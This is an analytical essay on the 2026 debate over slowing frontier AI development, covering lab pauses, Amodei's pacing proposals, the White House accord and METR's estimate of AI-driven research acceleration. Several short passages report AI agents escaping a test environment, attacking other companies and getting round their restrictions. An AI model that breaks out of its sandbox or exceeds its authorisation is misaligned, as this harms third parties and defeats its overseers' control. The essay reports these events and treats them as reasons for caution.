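On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it within a day or so, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They expected AI to automate much of AI research and feared that its abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

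The signatories thus accepted Ellul's description of their position but rejected his conclusion that nothing can be done. They were also trying to prepare before the need arose, whereas Winner's barn door is shut too late. However, they gave up little by making the request. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, they wanted the ability to brake but did not ask anybody to use it, and they disagreed among themselves. OpenAI endorsed the statement and placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

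OpenAI was by then already slowing parts of its own work. Its agents had escaped a test environment in July and attacked other companies, and Altman said this had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The larger pauses that followed differed a good deal in scope:

- On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in its September post *Path to Astra*.
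- On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped cyber evaluations by outside parties and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.
- In late September, after another agent got round its restrictions, OpenAI stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India quoted its promise to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume when it was confident of its additional safeguards.

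At the end of September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Each company made these interruptions before any law required it to, which counts against a strict reading of Ellul. But two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and the August pauses covered only some kinds of training. Each company also had selfish reasons to stop, since an agent that breaks into other firms' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and investigations, and customers don't want a model that ignores its instructions. Ellul could say that OpenAI withdrew a defective product, as any efficient manufacturer would. The shelved release is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, and Mythos remains the better case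 if Amodei's account is right.

Kelly's account fits the summer most easily. Nobody abandoned the technology, and several people changed when it came out.

### Seventeen days in September

On 12 September Amodei argued that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, citing the attack by OpenAI's agents and the growing use of AI to build AI. Pacing, as he used the term, meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm they had. It did not mean a halt to training. He thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

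Under his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports his condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States, which he wanted to prevent partly by restricting chip exports.

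Altman promised that OpenAI would match the offer on evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. This is close to Kelly's position, because it treats a technology's arrival as fixed and its release as a choice. Withholding new abilities does not address the main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

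Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Both governments described AI as a race and each cited the other's ambitions, much as a theory of rivalry predicts.

Yet both had agreed to something within seventeen days of the essay. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries, with another exchange due by November. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated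 Press, and is not enforceable in court. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed both developments and noted that the accord recommended steps similar to his own.

Neither document limits how fast anyone develops AI. The accord mostly commits companies to practices that the leading ones had already offered to adopt. This fits Winner's account of how large systems influence the authorities that supervise them, but a simpler explanation is that two and a half weeks is too short a time to write a law. Hotlines can also come before limits, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, though they had been negotiating about tests for five years.

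The legislators who wrote the strongest American state laws on AI seem not to have thought those laws were enough. In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies the laws regulate to coordinate, and said that joint efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### How much of the work AI does

The case for haste rests on something close to what Ellul called self-augmentation, in which technical progress produces more of itself with little decisive human intervention. When Ellul wrote, people still had to make every invention. AI companies now publish figures that allow something like a literal test of his idea.

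Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The same month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models produced most of the code at the major AI companies. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

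The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much it contributes to progress. If an engineer asks for ten versions of a program and keeps one, the AI has written all the code, but the engineer has chosen which version to use. Help Net Security reported in September that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

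Self-augmentation is a claim about speed, and the evidence on speed is disputed. In its public August report, Anthropic described a marked speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed twofold.

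The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier AI models, had been reading the private version. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, looked at internal scores and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on a set of standard tests had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

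Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other laboratories. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much research. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI. On the central estimate, AI would have added about 0.7 of the old pace (0.8 × 0.9) and everything else about 0.2.

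Employees who used the strongest internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. People often overrate such help, but the figure could be accurate and still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 55 days of the work twelve times as fast but doesn't speed up the other 45. The project now takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 45 days, so the pace could be at most about 2.2 times the old one until AI took over some of the remaining work.

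The important question is therefore whether that remaining work will keep slowing things down, and outsiders can't check the answer. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR considered most informative, as thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Half of Ellul's definition seems to be coming true at one company, where AI progress is probably speeding up AI progress. The other half, little decisive human intervention, does not yet hold. People direct the research, decide how much computing power to buy, and can decide to wait. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also noted that METR did not think AI could make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown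 Calls*, 2026).

The estimate also matters for Anthropic's own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which is two years of progress in one. However, the threshold refers to the pace of 2018–2024, whereas METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in that later period, 1.9 times that pace would put the company well past the threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer implies a pause if the company crosses it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

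### Fourteen days

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait, he suggested for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic would immediately adopt a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and might lengthen it later. The company had also moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, and the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

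A waiting period limits how often a new model can help build its successor. If every model does so, a 14-day wait still allows up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. A 14-day wait hardly matters when a new generation takes several months to build, but it would start to matter if generations took weeks, the situation Amodei wants to prevent. Researchers can also use the previous model in the meantime, so the real delay may be shorter than the wait.

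Häggström (2026) is scathing about the new offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the offer, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, whereas the law Amodei proposed would add about twelve to eighteen months.

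Amodei thinks the right wait is at least 60 days, but his company will accept only 14 on its own. The difference gives a rough idea of the effect of competition, and Ellul would attribute it to the demand for efficiency. Still, the company will accept some delay alone, and if Congress passed the rule for everyone, no American company would lose ground to another by obeying it.

Tech Trenches doubts whether even the six-week delay was a sacrifice. Anthropic had already told investors, in a 26 October filing, that it would delay the training run by more than a month to protect its models against theft. It released two new models on 9 November and sold shares to the public on the 19th. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see when training begins, which is the problem the 2023 letter had raised. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches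 believes that some delay did occur. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and the company itself decides what counts as such.

Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes it can bring great benefits safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out. The old scaling policy had at least tried to answer that by writing down thresholds in advance.

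Evaluators who work inside the company could settle some of these doubts, since they could see when training starts and which model the researchers are using. thezvi reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the access an employee has. METR met the same obstacle in its earlier, separate investigation. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that a public account of what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster. If he is right, some of the evidence that would let outsiders verify a slowdown would also help Anthropic's rivals speed up. Bank supervisors handle a similar conflict by reading confidential records without publishing them, but they also have legal powers to act on what they read, while the evaluators at Anthropic depend on the company for their access.
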